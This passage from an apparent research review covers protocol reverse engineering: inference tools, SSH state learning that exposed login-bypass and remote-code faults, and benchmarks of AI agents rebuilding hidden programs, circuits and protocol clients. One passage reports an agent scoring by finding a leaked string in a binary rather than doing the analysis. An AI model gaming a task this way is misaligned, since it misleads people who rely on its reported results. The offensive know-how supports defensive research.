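DynPRE's perfection score is 0.50 in its developers' paper but 0.24 in the BinPRE paper. BinPRE has an F1 of 0.86 in its own paper but 0.39 in the comparison by Xu and colleagues, whose tool SEMPRE uses a language model. These gaps are larger than many of the improvements that papers report.

DynPRE's average score dropped even on the five protocols that appear in both sets of tests (Modbus, S7comm, DNS, TFTP and HTTP), so different protocols don't explain the drop. On those five, its average was about 0.53 in its developers' tests with 100 messages and 0.21 in Jiang and colleagues' tests. Its scores on Modbus and DNS were similar in both, but its score fell from 0.83 to 0.03 on HTTP and from 0.71 to 0.07 on TFTP.

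HTTP scores from the two papers are hardly comparable, because the published figures suggest that the tests were quite different. BinaryInferno found no correct HTTP boundaries in either. In Luo and colleagues' 100-message test, it still classified about 99% of the positions between bytes correctly, so at most about 1% of those positions were true boundaries. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, it classified about 83% correctly, and the other tools' scores imply that roughly a sixth of the positions were true boundaries. Longer message bodies in Luo and colleagues' data, or a finer division of the headers in Jiang and colleagues' data, would produce such a difference.

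BinPRE's score dropped partly because Xu and colleagues count whole fields, while Jiang and colleagues' F1 counts field boundaries. But on S7comm, BinPRE found 60% of whole fields in its developers' tests and only 2% in the later ones, so the stricter count can't be the main reason for the drop on that protocol. The BinPRE repository included only the Modbus messages from the earlier tests, so Xu and colleagues had to use different messages for the other protocols. On Modbus, BinPRE scored 1.00 in both sets of tests.

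Some of the tools tested are also reimplementations. Jiang and colleagues rewrote Polyglot, AutoFormat and Tupni from the published descriptions, because the code was not public, and checked the results against examples in the original papers. Xu and colleagues rewrote DynPRE and BinaryInferno, saying the original code was unavailable, although Luo and colleagues had published a link to DynPRE and listed BinaryInferno as public. A reimplementation can easily perform worse than the original, and researchers have no strong incentive to tune a tool that competes with their own.

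For tools that use a binary, results also depend on the choice of server. Two implementations of one protocol accept the same messages but may parse them quite differently, as the DNP3 example suggests. Comparing tools within one paper is therefore safer than comparing a new system's score with an old one from elsewhere. Even within a paper, the tool its authors built nearly always scores best.

### Learning the state machines of real servers

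The tools above concentrate on message formats. Other researchers have used active learning, of which L* is the classic example, to infer the state machines of real implementations. *Finding SSH Strict Key Exchange Violations by State Learning* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) compares these studies. The first study it lists, from 2015, learned 16 state machines for TLS with at most 13 kinds of message. By 2025 another group had learned 1,304 TLS machines with 60 kinds. Studies of Bluetooth Low Energy in 2021 and 2022 learned seven and eight machines with at most nine kinds.

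Bäumer and colleagues studied SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to a remote computer. In 2024 they had presented the Terrapin attack, in which someone who controls the connection between client and server can delete messages from the start of the encrypted session. The attack relied on SSH allowing optional messages during the handshake, the opening exchange that sets up encryption. SSH developers responded with a stricter handshake, in which a server must end the connection if it receives an unnecessary message. Bäumer and colleagues wanted to know whether servers enforced this rule. A server that doesn't enforce it still works normally with clients that follow the protocol, so ordinary use doesn't reveal the fault.

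The learner could send 94 kinds of message, against at most 21 in earlier SSH studies. These included messages that only a server should send, messages that belong to later stages of the conversation, and message numbers that SSH has not assigned. The system learned 33 state machines, one for each combination of server and key exchange method, covering ten servers with up to five methods each.

As the theory predicts, checking the learner's guesses was the hard part. Trying every sequence of six messages would take about 690 billion tests, or about 220 years at 100 tests a second. Bäumer and colleagues instead took the normal handshake, which has four client messages in most versions, and inserted up to two extra messages in every possible position. This produced 133,011 sequences, or 186,121 for a version with five client messages. They added 10,000 random sequences of 5 to 15 messages.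 The tests could still miss a fault that needs three stray messages in particular places, but they thoroughly checked whether servers tolerate any stray message, which was the question about the new handshake.

Seven of the ten servers broke the new rule, and two of the faults were critical. In Tectia SSH, an attacker who had an account on the server and controlled the connection could log a victim into the attacker's account and then read what the victim typed. In the SSH server that comes with the programming language Erlang, anyone who could reach the server over the network could run code on it without logging in. Bäumer and colleagues say they found this second fault because they included messages that are forbidden during the handshake. Both developers confirmed the findings and supplied updates.

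Bäumer and colleagues knew the message formats from the SSH specification and did not have to infer them. They wrote their own SSH implementation to turn each abstract input into a real message, with correct lengths, padding and encryption. The same software simplified the server's replies so that the learner would not treat a fresh random number as new behaviour. They also stress that choosing the inputs takes expert knowledge of the protocol. The experiment is very good evidence that probing can reveal hidden behaviour in a state machine once somebody understands the messages, but it provides almost no evidence about how to gain that understanding.

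Even with all this help, the learner did not finish for Tectia SSH, the router software LANCOM LCOS or one configuration of a third server, so the researchers stopped it after an hour and analysed its latest model. Another server, Bitvise SSH, stored messages during a repeated key exchange and processed them later, so nearly every message created a new state. The researchers avoided this by closing the connection at that point. Servers sometimes gave different replies to the same sequence, in which case the system repeated the sequence and took a majority vote.

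The resulting models can be quite small. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026) uses 18 TLS models from earlier research as a benchmark. They have 6 to 16 states and 8 to 11 inputs. The number of states depends on the chosen inputs. A model with ten kinds of message describes only what the server does with those ten.

Kruger and colleagues also measured how much prior knowledge helps. In many protocols, most messages cause errors most of the time, and after an error every further message fails. An algorithm that knows exactly which sequences lead to errors can skip them. For the largest model in their tests, a component of a chip-making machine with 115 states, such an algorithm needed 8,368 inputs on average. A standard algorithm without this knowledge had found 27 states when it reached its limit of a million inputs.

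Nobody would have such a complete and correct list for a real undocumented protocol, or even for TLS. Kruger and colleagues therefore tried more realistic lists for TLS, which they wrote themselves from the public standard, generated from it with ChatGPT-5, or derived from recorded traces. An algorithm that treated such lists only as hints performed about as well as one with no list, and it never learned a wrong model in the tests of faulty lists. An algorithm that used the researchers' own cautious list to rule out certain sequences was consistently faster. But when an algorithm also treated this list as complete, which it wasn't, every model it learned was wrong.

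### Recovering sensor readings from industrial traffic

The Modbus example left open what register 5 measures. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (Sheng, Zhao and two co-authors, 2026) addresses this problem for water plants. A process variable is a measurement, such as a tank's level, or the state of a device, such as a valve. The paper's tool, PVParser, finds the bytes that carry each variable and identifies that variable.

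PVParser can do this because it has a second source of information, the historian, which is a database where plants usually keep selected readings. If a group of bytes, read as a number, rises and falls just as a tank's recorded level does, those bytes almost certainly carry that level.

PVParser first looks for requests and replies that repeat on a regular cycle, since historians usually collect readings that way. It then divides the replies into fields. A reply of 129 bytes can be divided in about 10^38 ways, and the test data included replies of up to 1,469 bytes. The tool concentrates on the bytes that change and explores many possible divisions with a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. It evaluates each division as a whole, so that an early mistake does not make all the later fields wrong. Finally, it compares the decoded values with the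 historian's records by shape over time, distribution and range.

Sheng and colleagues tested PVParser on recordings from two research facilities in Singapore, a water treatment plant called SWaT and a water distribution system called WADI. After 35 minutes of training data, it correctly identified 35 of 36 changing variables in SWaT and 26 of 28 in WADI, with no false identifications, for F1 scores of 0.99 and 0.96. The best of six older tools scored 0.74 and 0.67. NetPlier scored 0.67 and 0.25, and BinaryInferno scored 0.50 and 0.44. The researchers had to adapt these tools, several of which came from work on cars, and they note that the scores are not comparable with those in the original papers.

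To succeed, PVParser needs historian records, unencrypted traffic, messages that repeat often with a fixed layout, and a known field that gives the message type. Sheng and Zhao describe a defender who has all of these but lacks an up-to-date description of the plant's own data layout. An intruder who had only captured the traffic would lack the historian records needed to tell a tank level from a flow rate.

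Values that never change remain a problem for PVParser, as they do for every method that only observes. It recovered just one of six constant variables across the two plants. A decoded variable counts as correct if it matches more than 95% of the historian's records. When the researchers required every record to match, the number of correct variables in SWaT fell from 35 to 24. They attribute most of the drop to readings that the historian and the network captured at slightly different moments.

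More than 95% of the messages in SWaT that carry process variables pass between controllers and never reach the historian. PVParser found 12 of the 13 variables that two experts identified by hand in part of this traffic, missing only a valve that did not move during the recording. The recovered values could help defenders detect attacks in which controllers use manipulated values while the historian receives harmless-looking ones. In one simulated attack of this kind, adding the recovered values to the historian data raised an existing detector's F1 score from 0.15 to 0.93.

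### Disguising the format on purpose

All of the protocols so far had formats that their designers made easy for programs to read. In 2018 Duchêne and colleagues tested formats designed to be hard to infer. Their software applies random transformations to the specification of a message format, such as splitting a field or reordering fields. Every transformation is reversible, so the receiver can recover the original content. The software then generates the code that reads and writes the disguised messages, and developers can produce a new version at any time.

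The transformations remove many of the clues that inference tools use to align messages and find fields. Messages of one type are normally easy to line up because they share long runs of bytes, and tools often rely on familiar separators to find the ends of fields. The software also spreads the code that assembles a message across the program, so someone with the binary cannot simply find one function that holds the plain version.

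To test their protocol obfuscation, Duchêne and colleagues asked an expert who had contributed to Netzob to analyse a trace of four Modbus requests and their replies. He recovered the exact format of the unobfuscated messages in less than half an hour. When they applied one transformation to each field, he had no relevant results after more than two hours.

The transformations added little overhead. With one transformation per field, the Modbus code was about 1.9 times as long as before, and reading a message took 0.01 milliseconds on average. With four per field, the code was 6.4 times as long, reading took 0.09 milliseconds, and the average message grew from 30 to 42 bytes. HTTP messages took longer, but never more than 2.8 milliseconds.

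Duchêne and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment was very small, with one expert and one protocol. The expert may also have recognised Modbus in the first test. If so, the disguise mainly stopped him from recalling a known answer. The test covered only trace analysis, although the design was meant to resist someone who also had the binary.

No later study appears to have established how many transformations a designer would need to defeat a modern tool, or whether probing or access to a binary would get around them. The main evaluations of DynPRE and BinPRE used ordinary public protocols, and PVParser requires a stable layout. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, includes an invented protocol disguised in similar ways, with an unfamiliar header layout, encryption with altered constants, and many working features that don't affect the score.

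## Experiments with language models on unknown systems

Whereas a purpose-built tool looks for patterns its developers specified, a language model can propose its own rules for almost any kind of system. To test how well models infer such rules, researchers hide a system's program and let the model see only how the system behaves. Most of the hidden systems are small functions, players in computer games or electronic circuits rather than network protocols, because researchers can produce many of them and score the answers automatically.

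### Learning from examples alone

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on three kinds of black box. Some were short programs that turned a list of numbers into one number. Others were formal languages, which produced strings that followed a rule, such as a run of As followed by the same number of Bs. The rest were versions of an equation used in economics to calculate which of two baskets of goods is worth more to a consumer. GPT-4o saw between 2 and 100 random examples and then had to state the rule. Another version of GPT-4o graded the descriptions of the programs and languages. For the equation, the researchers measured how far GPT-4o's estimates were from the true values.

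GPT-4o's scores levelled off at about 10 examples. Geng and colleagues compared it with Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to each candidate rule and updates those probabilities with every example. The Bayesian algorithms kept improving up to 100 examples, so the extra examples contained useful information that GPT-4o did not use. The trace-based tools that Luo and colleagues tested also gained little from more messages, but probably because those messages contained little new information. With very few examples, GPT-4o did better than the Bayesian algorithms on the programs and languages, perhaps because its training had given it good expectations about likely rules.

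The researchers then examined 20 bad answers for each kind of black box and found two main failures. In overcomplication, the model reads too much into the data and proposes a needlessly complex rule. In overlooking, it ignores some of the data or settles for a vague conclusion. Overcomplication accounted for 17 of the 20 bad answers on programs, and overlooking for 16 of the 20 on the equation. On the languages, there were 8 cases of overcomplication and 11 of overlooking. In protocol work, overcomplication might mean mistaking a constant field for a checksum, and overlooking might mean proposing a format that doesn't fit some of the recorded messages.

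Newer models can reproduce much of a hidden program's behaviour from records alone, even when the program is much longer. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) uses 75 hidden programs that play computer games, 15 for each of five games. The games include poker and BattleSnake, in which snakes compete for food on a grid. Language models had written the programs, which are 29 to 443 lines long, for an earlier tournament. The model under test has to write a program that makes the same choices as the hidden one. It gets five rounds, and in each it receives records of the hidden program playing 20 opponents, compares its own program's choices with them and revises its code.

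The score depends on how different the two programs' actions are in the same situation, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. Betting 90 chips where the hidden program bets 100 is a small difference, and folding is a large one. The researchers average this distance over games that the model has not seen, then calculate how much of the starting distance the model has removed:

recovery = 1 − (lowest distance in any round / distance of the simple starter program)

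If the starter program has a distance of 0.50 and the model's best attempt has 0.14, for example, recovery is 72%.

From records alone, GPT-5 reached an average distance of 0.16, compared with 0.35 for a baseline that tried a few other programs from the same collection without any learning. When the models could also probe, the twelve agents in the main comparison closed between 34% and 72% of the starting distance, and GPT-5 closed the most. Near-perfect copies, which closed at least 99% of the distance, were rare, and no agent produced them for more than 7 of the 75 programs.

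### What probing adds

Geng and colleagues also let GPT-4o choose its own queries after seeing 10 random examples. For a formal language, it could check whether a string was valid, as L* does. Performance improved on all three kinds of black box and kept improving with more queries. In one case, the hidden rule required equal numbers of As and Bs followed by twice as many Cs. GPT-4o's first hypothesis allowed the numbers of As and Bs to differ. The black box rejected strings that GPT-4o built on this assumption, and the model then found the right rule. Random valid strings alone would not have directly contradicted the looser rule.

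GPT-4o did worse when the researchers gave it the same queries and answers as a finished list than when it had asked the questions itself, so better data alone does not explain the benefit of choosing queries. When they gave GPT-4o's data to Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, Llama did about as well as it had with random examples, or slightly better, but always worse than when it made its own queries. Geng and colleagues conclude that a model benefits from testing its own beliefs, as people do in similar experiments.

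Some of the apparent benefit of asking may come from extra reasoning. A model that received the finished list missed the pauses in which the questioner analysed the data so far, and those pauses help by themselves. When GPT-4o could analyse freely once every five queries, its score rose from 43.4 to 50.8 on the programs and from 24.1 to 34.7 on the languages.

In RevengeBench, a model probes a hidden program by writing an opponent for it to play against. The model can't put the hidden program directly into a chosen situation, so it has to write an opponent that will lead the game there. In BattleSnake, GPT-5 wrote an opponent that always chose among safe moves in a fixed order. GPT-5 inferred that the hidden snake avoided unsafe squares, headed for the nearest food and preferred vertical moves when two routes were equally short.

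Rahmani and colleagues ran four models with and without probing. The table gives the average distance from the hidden programs across the five games, so lower is better.

| Model | Observation only | Observation and probing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Probing helped in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and game, but usually not by much. Only DeepSeek's average gain was substantial. GPT-5.4-mini did much worse on BattleSnake when it could probe, with a distance of 0.32 instead of 0.21. Each model was run only once per hidden program, and repeated runs of Gemma varied a lot in three of the five games, so differences of 0.01 mean very little. Probing also gave the models additional games to learn from, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from choosing the games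 and how much from having more of them.

The quality of the probes seems to explain part of the difference between models. GPT-5 designed opponents to survive for a long time, which would expose the hidden program to many situations, while GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that did nothing. The busiest models used all 30 of their steps in about 70% of rounds, sometimes by running the same faulty script repeatedly. Depending on the model, 16% to 55% of the final programs were worse than an earlier version. The recovery score doesn't reflect this because it counts only the best round.

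Changing the set-up affected GPT-5.5's results more than probing affected those of most models. Its average distance fell from 0.15 with the basic software the researchers used for all models to 0.12 with OpenAI's Codex software, and to 0.08 with Codex and a higher reasoning effort. The main ranking probably understates what the strongest models could do.

The small gains from probing are consistent with the theory, in which queries make a hard problem fairly easy. The theory concerns exact identification, including behaviour that ordinary use never reveals. Rahmani and colleagues instead measured average agreement in ordinary games, where a rare exception hardly affects the score. A benchmark that penalised every missed exception would be a better test of probing.

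### Circuits seen only from their pins

*ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) set a task of this stricter kind, in which agents had to rebuild 18 open-source circuits, including processors, an image decoder, a cipher and a network interface. An agent could set a circuit's inputs, advance its clock and read its outputs, but the circuit ran in a separate container that the agent could not access. In the black-box setting, most inputs and outputs had numbers instead of names. The agent was told their width and direction, which signals were the clock and the reset, and how any attached memory worked. It had six hours to submit a full replacement, specified gate by gate.

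Hidden tests then compared the replacement with the original, clock cycle by clock cycle. A trial counted as a full pass only if the replacement passed every test. In a second setting, the agent also received a description of the circuit's purpose and each pin's function. Each model had three attempts at each circuit, or 54 trials per setting. The test score in the table is the average share of tests passed, with longer tests counting for more.

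| Model | Full passes, black box | Full passes, with description | Test score, black box | Test score, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 21 | 61.6% | 68.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 25 | 75.9% | 78.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 | 21.0% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2 | 3 | 5.3% | 17.8% |
| Qwen4-Max | 1 | 0 | 5.0% | 8.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.2% | 4.9% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performed far better than the other models without probing more often. In the black-box setting, they made 49 and 55 calls to the probing tool in their median trials, while the other models made between 56 and 104. One call can contain many inputs, so the number of calls is a poor measure of how much data a model collected. Still, the counts suggest that the leading models chose better experiments or made better use of the results.

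In one successful trial, GPT-6 Astra held a circuit's input constant and saw one nonzero result in every 1,024 samples. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, produces this pattern when the signal is constant. Traffic between the circuit and its memory was also consistent with a Fourier transform. Further experiments showed how the circuit rounded numbers, what it did when a frame of data ended early, and that a reset cleared the control state but kept the data. The agent built a model of the circuit, checked it, and passed all 101 hidden tests.

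Across both settings, agents passed no tests in 288 of the 648 trials, although they had submitted a valid circuit in 239 of those. Claude Opus 5.5 never passed more than one of the 138 tests for an accelerator that runs part of a neural network, although it correctly recognised what the circuit was in at least one trial. In two of its six attempts, its replacement circuit never signalled that a result was ready, so a receiver could not have accepted any results.

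Another 25 trials scored above 99% without a full pass. The network circuit, the benchmark's closest equivalent to a network protocol, shows what such trials missed. Claude Opus 5.5 passed all 169 of the circuit's tests in five of six trials. In the other trial, the agent worked out how the circuit broadcasts within a local network but never tried the special address that reaches everyone on that network. Its version treated that address as a distant computer, so it failed 25 tests.

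In a black-box trial, GPT-6 Astra missed an even rarer case on the same circuit, which uses the Address Resolution Protocol (ARP). Computers use ARP to find the hardware address that belongs to an IP address. The circuit also answers an unusual reverse request, which the model never tried, so it failed the two tests that depended on it. In a separate trial with the description, the model tried twelve ARP operation codes, discovered that the circuit answers the reverse request, and passed every test. The description had named ARP, which may have prompted the search. But Gou and colleagues did not compare chosen probes with a fixed set of inputs, so their results don't show how much adaptive probing contributed overall.

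Results also varied between attempts. Kimi K3.1 Pro's three black-box versions of the Fourier circuit passed 0, 101 and 83 of the 101 tests. Across all combinations of model, circuit and setting, pass@3, the share of tasks solved by at least one of three attempts, was 20%, compared with 15.7% for a single attempt. The gain was small because a model that failed a circuit once usually failed it every time.

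### Recognition and recall

The agents in ChiProgramBench passed only when they recognised the type of circuit or its broader class. In 183 of the 324 black-box trials, the agent named the specific type and used that knowledge, and in another 24 it identified a broader class. All 51 full passes came from these 207 trials. Even then, only 44 of the 183 exact identifications led to a full pass.

This may be why the descriptions helped so little. They raised the average test score from 28.3% to 31.8%, and the 95% interval for the gain includes zero. Nearly all the gain came from three circuits, and scores tended to rise more on circuits that agents seldom recognised without a description.

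Recognising a Fourier transform from its output is a legitimate inference that a human engineer would also make. Contamination is a separate worry because the original designs are public and, as Gou and colleagues acknowledge, an agent may remember details it never measured. In the successful Fourier trial, the agent found the rounding rule by experiment, which is somewhat reassuring, but a test with public designs can't rule out that memory helped elsewhere.

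The Modbus example raised the same problem for documented protocols. Chen, Goldwasser and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *RFCLLM*, provide a rough measure of how much models remember. They wrote 1,482 questions about the state machines of 16 published internet protocols, including TCP, which carries most web traffic, and several email protocols. Eight models answered the questions under three conditions: from memory, with passages from the official standard, and with a complete table of the state machine. The table below gives the best score any model achieved in each condition, where 1 is perfect.

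| Question | From memory | With passages chosen by an expert | With the complete state machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens next, given a state and an event? | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| What could cause a given change of state? | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| Which states could have come before? | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| What are all the routes between two states? | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.82 |

The models clearly remember a good deal, but with many gaps. Reading the right passages improved the best scores by only 0.05 to 0.14. These figures probably understate what the models know, because the complete table contains the wording of the expected answers, while a model answering from memory has to find equivalent words. One of the automatic graders was crude enough to accept "Disconnected" as a match for "Connected". The newest models in the test included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are older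 than the leaders in ChiProgramBench.

None of the questions included traffic, so a correct answer shows that the model can recall or read about a protocol, not that it can infer one. This matters most when a real system departs from its documentation. Seven of the ten SSH servers that Bäumer and colleagues tested broke a published rule, so a model that recited the standard would have described those seven incorrectly. A model also can't recall the rules of a protocol that nobody published. When a test uses a documented protocol, scoring the model without traffic as well would show how much of its final score required no inference.

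### Models that start from network traffic

Experiments that give a language model raw traffic from proprietary protocols would be the most direct evidence, but they seem to be uncommon. Of the 48 peer-reviewed studies in the survey *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering*, 16 start from decompiled code and only one uses raw bytes as its main input. The survey attributes this pattern to convenience, since language models handle text-like material more easily than bytes. It covers work up to July 2026 and leaves out preprints, so it may have missed relevant experiments.

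The exception, which Yahui Yang and three co-authors published in *Information Fusion* in 2026, combined raw data from proprietary industrial protocols with existing protocol knowledge. They used DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and compared it with other models, including two versions of Qwen3-235B. Adding outside knowledge is sensible for building a useful tool, but it means the study doesn't measure what a model can learn from traffic alone. The survey lists no public code or accuracy figures for the study, which used a benchmark made for proprietary industrial protocols rather than a standard one.

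Other work on raw messages assumes that the protocol is known. *PAIEL*, by Kaneko, Okada and colleagues, describes a system that explains single packets to security analysts. It handles BACnet, which controls equipment in buildings, and DNP3. Ordinary software first reads the field that identifies the requested service, looks up that service in a database made from the protocol's specification, and passes the description to a language model with other background material. They found that this produced better explanations than common ways of using a language model, including one that relied on the model's own knowledge. An undocumented protocol would have no specification from which to build the database, and the software could not find the service field without knowing the format.

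### Games, circuits and real protocols

The most obvious difference between these substitutes and an undocumented protocol is that the model starts with more information. In RevengeBench, it knows the rules of the game and the form of every action. In ChiProgramBench, it knows the width of each input and output, which is a bit like receiving a message already split into unnamed fields. The black boxes given to GPT-4o accepted lists and strings whose parts were plainly visible. These experiments therefore test how well models infer what the parts mean and how a system's state changes. They provide almost no evidence on how well models can divide an unbroken sequence of bytes into fields, which is very hard for trace-based tools.

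ChiProgramBench most closely matches a state machine that someone can probe. Its circuits keep state between inputs, some respond only after the right sequence, and no teacher tells the agent whether its model is correct. In RevengeBench, the model can reach an interesting situation only by playing towards it, much as a protocol client may have to log in before it can use other functions. The small functions in Geng and colleagues' experiments have no memory between queries, and the experiments are useful mainly as a controlled comparison of learning from observation and learning from queries.

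The standard of success also depends on the purpose. A replacement circuit has to produce every output at the right moment, while someone who wants to use a device may need only a few commands. Many of the circuits that failed by a small margin might have been good enough for that use. Rahmani and colleagues found direct evidence that an incomplete reconstruction can be useful. They asked five models to write programs that would beat a hidden player. Every model won more often with the imperfect reconstruction than with the rules alone, and more often still with the hidden player's actual code. The weakest models gained the most. But if the aim is to establish that an interface is safe, the rare cases that the agents missed may be the important ones.

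The experiments also made probing much easier than it often is in practice. Agents could restart a circuit at any time, and the game programs never changed their behavior when an opponent acted suspiciously. No server required a password, limited the number of attempts or alerted its owner, and the agents could try any input without breaking anything.

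## Experiments in which agents also have the program

An agent that has the client's binary has the rules for the client's side of the protocol, however hard they are to read, so it doesn't have to wait for a rare message to appear in a trace. But the server may make checks that the client doesn't, or offer functions that this client never requests.

An early experiment gives some idea of how much source code adds to what a model remembers. In *Unleashing the Power of LLM to Infer State Machine*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked a language model for the state machine of strongSwan, a program that sets up encrypted connections using the public protocol IKEv2. From memory, the model listed 4 states and 12 transitions. With the relevant source code, it listed 8 states and 20 transitions, and 95% of its answer was correct. The paper reports 43% for the answer from memory and calls both figures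 precision. The lower one may be recall, because 10 of strongSwan's 23 true transitions is 43.48%, and no whole number of transitions out of 12 gives that percentage.

Remembering the IKEv2 standard perfectly would not have been enough either, because the standard defines 17 transitions and the four implementations that Wei and colleagues examined by hand had between 19 and 65.

### Evidence from a running binary

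Xu and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the model has a binary and no source code. They first gave o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, 179 messages from four protocols and asked it to find the fields without other help. It scored an F1 of 0.69 on Modbus and less than 0.50 on S7comm, FTP and DNS. It often invented fields and labelled similar messages inconsistently. A later table in their paper lists much higher scores for o3 on two of these protocols, 0.80 on S7comm and 0.70 on DNS, and they don't explain the difference. Across eight protocols, the unaided model averaged 0.53.

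The full system, SEMPRE, runs the program that receives the messages. It records which instructions handle which bytes and where the program loops over its input, then gives this record to o3 along with the message. Starting from the first byte, o3 proposes up to five places where the first field might end. It scores each partial layout from 0, if it fits all the evidence, to 1, if it contradicts all of it. SEMPRE drops the layouts with high scores and extends the others until it reaches the end of the message.

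Some messages carry a second protocol inside the first. In one EtherNet/IP message, for example, an embedded message in another industrial protocol takes up nearly half the bytes. When o3 identifies a likely embedded message, SEMPRE repeats the search inside it. o3 then labels each field, and SEMPRE keeps the labels with the highest confidence while it divides the rest of the message again. A high-confidence label can
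 narrow the options, since a length field limits where the following data can end.

SEMPRE averaged 0.76 for finding fields, 0.72 for identifying their data types and 0.74 for identifying their functions. BinPRE, the best of the older tools compared, scored 0.39, 0.14 and 0.35. These averages pool the fields of all messages. EtherNet/IP, which has about 40% of the fields, therefore affects them much more than Modbus, on which BinPRE found every field.

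Searching inside embedded messages helped most with finding fields. In a smaller test with ten messages per protocol, it raised the average score from 0.58 to 0.76. Going back over the message with fixed labels didn't change that score, but it raised the score for functions from 0.58 to 0.74.

All eight protocols have public documentation, which was probably in o3's training data. Xu and colleagues repeated the test with an instruction not to use any background knowledge of the protocols. SEMPRE's score for fields hardly changed, at 0.72, but its scores for types and functions fell to 0.45 and 0.43. But an instruction can't remove what a model learned in training. Under the same instruction, unaided o3's score fell from 0.80 to 0.18 on S7comm but rose from 0.70 to 0.87 on DNS, which is hard to explain if the instruction simply removed its knowledge.

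A better test used three little-known protocols from GitHub projects. SEMPRE scored 0.71 for fields and 0.77 for functions, while the unaided model scored 0.52 and 0.43. But this test had only 26 messages, and on one of the three protocols the unaided model scored slightly higher than SEMPRE for fields.

SEMPRE also analysed ten messages from Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices, and found every boundary in nine of them. BinPRE failed almost completely because Mirai reads each message twice and BinPRE assumes that a program reads it once. When the researchers gave BinPRE information about the second reading, its F1 rose to 0.55, still below SEMPRE's 0.83. Mirai's source code is public, so recall from training data could have helped SEMPRE here too.

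The average for fields fell from 0.76 with o3 to 0.58 with a DeepSeek model and 0.49 with Hy3, so Xu and colleagues seem generous in describing the results with other language models as comparable. The choice of model evidently matters a lot, and o3 is now well behind the best models.

### A private protocol

In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Jeremy Spence and colleagues present SRE-Bench, which uses programs written for the benchmark and kept secret so that it can test models on code they have never seen. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 programs, averaging about 16,900 lines each. The programs cover network protocols, games, file compression, malware and firmware. Compiling them in different ways, with and without protection against analysis, produced 262 binaries with six tasks each. Because the binaries remain private, anyone who wants to test a model has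 to ask the benchmark's developers to run it. Some of the paper's contributors work for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models it tests.

The developers also had agents look for ways to score without doing the analysis. In an early version of one program, the binary still contained the name of a hidden behaviour as readable text, and an agent found the trigger by searching for text. The developers removed the name and added an automatic check for similar leaks.

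In the protocol task, the agent receives a client binary and five partial traces, with no specification. It has to write its own client, which may connect to a live server once and send at most 64 messages. The task has six milestones. The early ones require correctly framed messages and a completed encrypted handshake, and the last requires completing every stage correctly in one session. A serious violation of the protocol voids the run. The server uses a new key for each session, so replaying an old session doesn't work, and it never reports the score.

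An agent can't learn much by probing with only 64 messages, far fewer than L* or DynPRE would need for a protocol of this size. The task therefore mainly measures how well the agent understands the binary, which is then checked against the server. This is stricter than an F1 score for fields, because a perfectly formed message still fails if it is sent at the wrong stage.

There are four protocol programs, one each in C, C++, Rust and Go, with 16 versions of each. They seem to implement the same protocol, since the developers check all four against a shared set of recorded conversations. If so, the 64 protocol binaries test agents on many versions of one design, and agents could find another design easier or harder.

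Eight models attempted the benchmark with their public safeguards on and a limit of 500 steps and six hours per binary. The scores in the table are averages out of 6 and exclude runs that could not be graded because the model refused or ran out of context.

| Model | Protocols | All five areas | Gradable runs, of 262 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.88 | 3.69 | 254 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.84 | 5.55 | 181 |
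| Claude Fable 5.1 | 3.05 | 2.58 | 223 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.00 | 1.91 | 256 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.59 | 0.85 | 262 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.42 | 1.02 | 262 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 218 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 262 |

Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), a results page from an organisation that helped develop the benchmark, scores ungraded runs as zero. With that scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol averages 4.42 of six milestones on the protocol binaries and completes all six on 66% of them. In the individual runs listed on the page, the model reached all six milestones on 31 of the 32 unprotected protocol binaries and four on the other, at roughly $7 to $69 per binary. On the 26 protected binaries with a gradable result, it reached all six only 11 times and averaged 3.6.

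GPT-5.6 Sol thus had almost no difficulty recovering the protocol from an ordinary, unprotected client, even though the protocol was new, encrypted and full of distracting features. This result is the strongest evidence from these experiments that an agent can recover a working protocol.

### Results without safeguards or a budget cap

OpenAI and Anthropic also ran five models internally, with the cyber safeguards off and no budget cap. Each model made four attempts at every binary. In the next table, pass@1 is the share of attempts that completed all six tasks, and pass@4 is the share of binaries solved in at least one of the four attempts. The figures for protocols and games are averaged across the four programming languages.

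| Model | All areas, pass@1 | All areas, pass@4 | Protocols, pass@1 | Games, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 94.5% | 68.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 98.1% | 89.8% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 56.8% | 72.5% | 96.5% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 68.7% | 94.1% | 12.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 53.9% | 61.8% | 98.4% | 5.1% |

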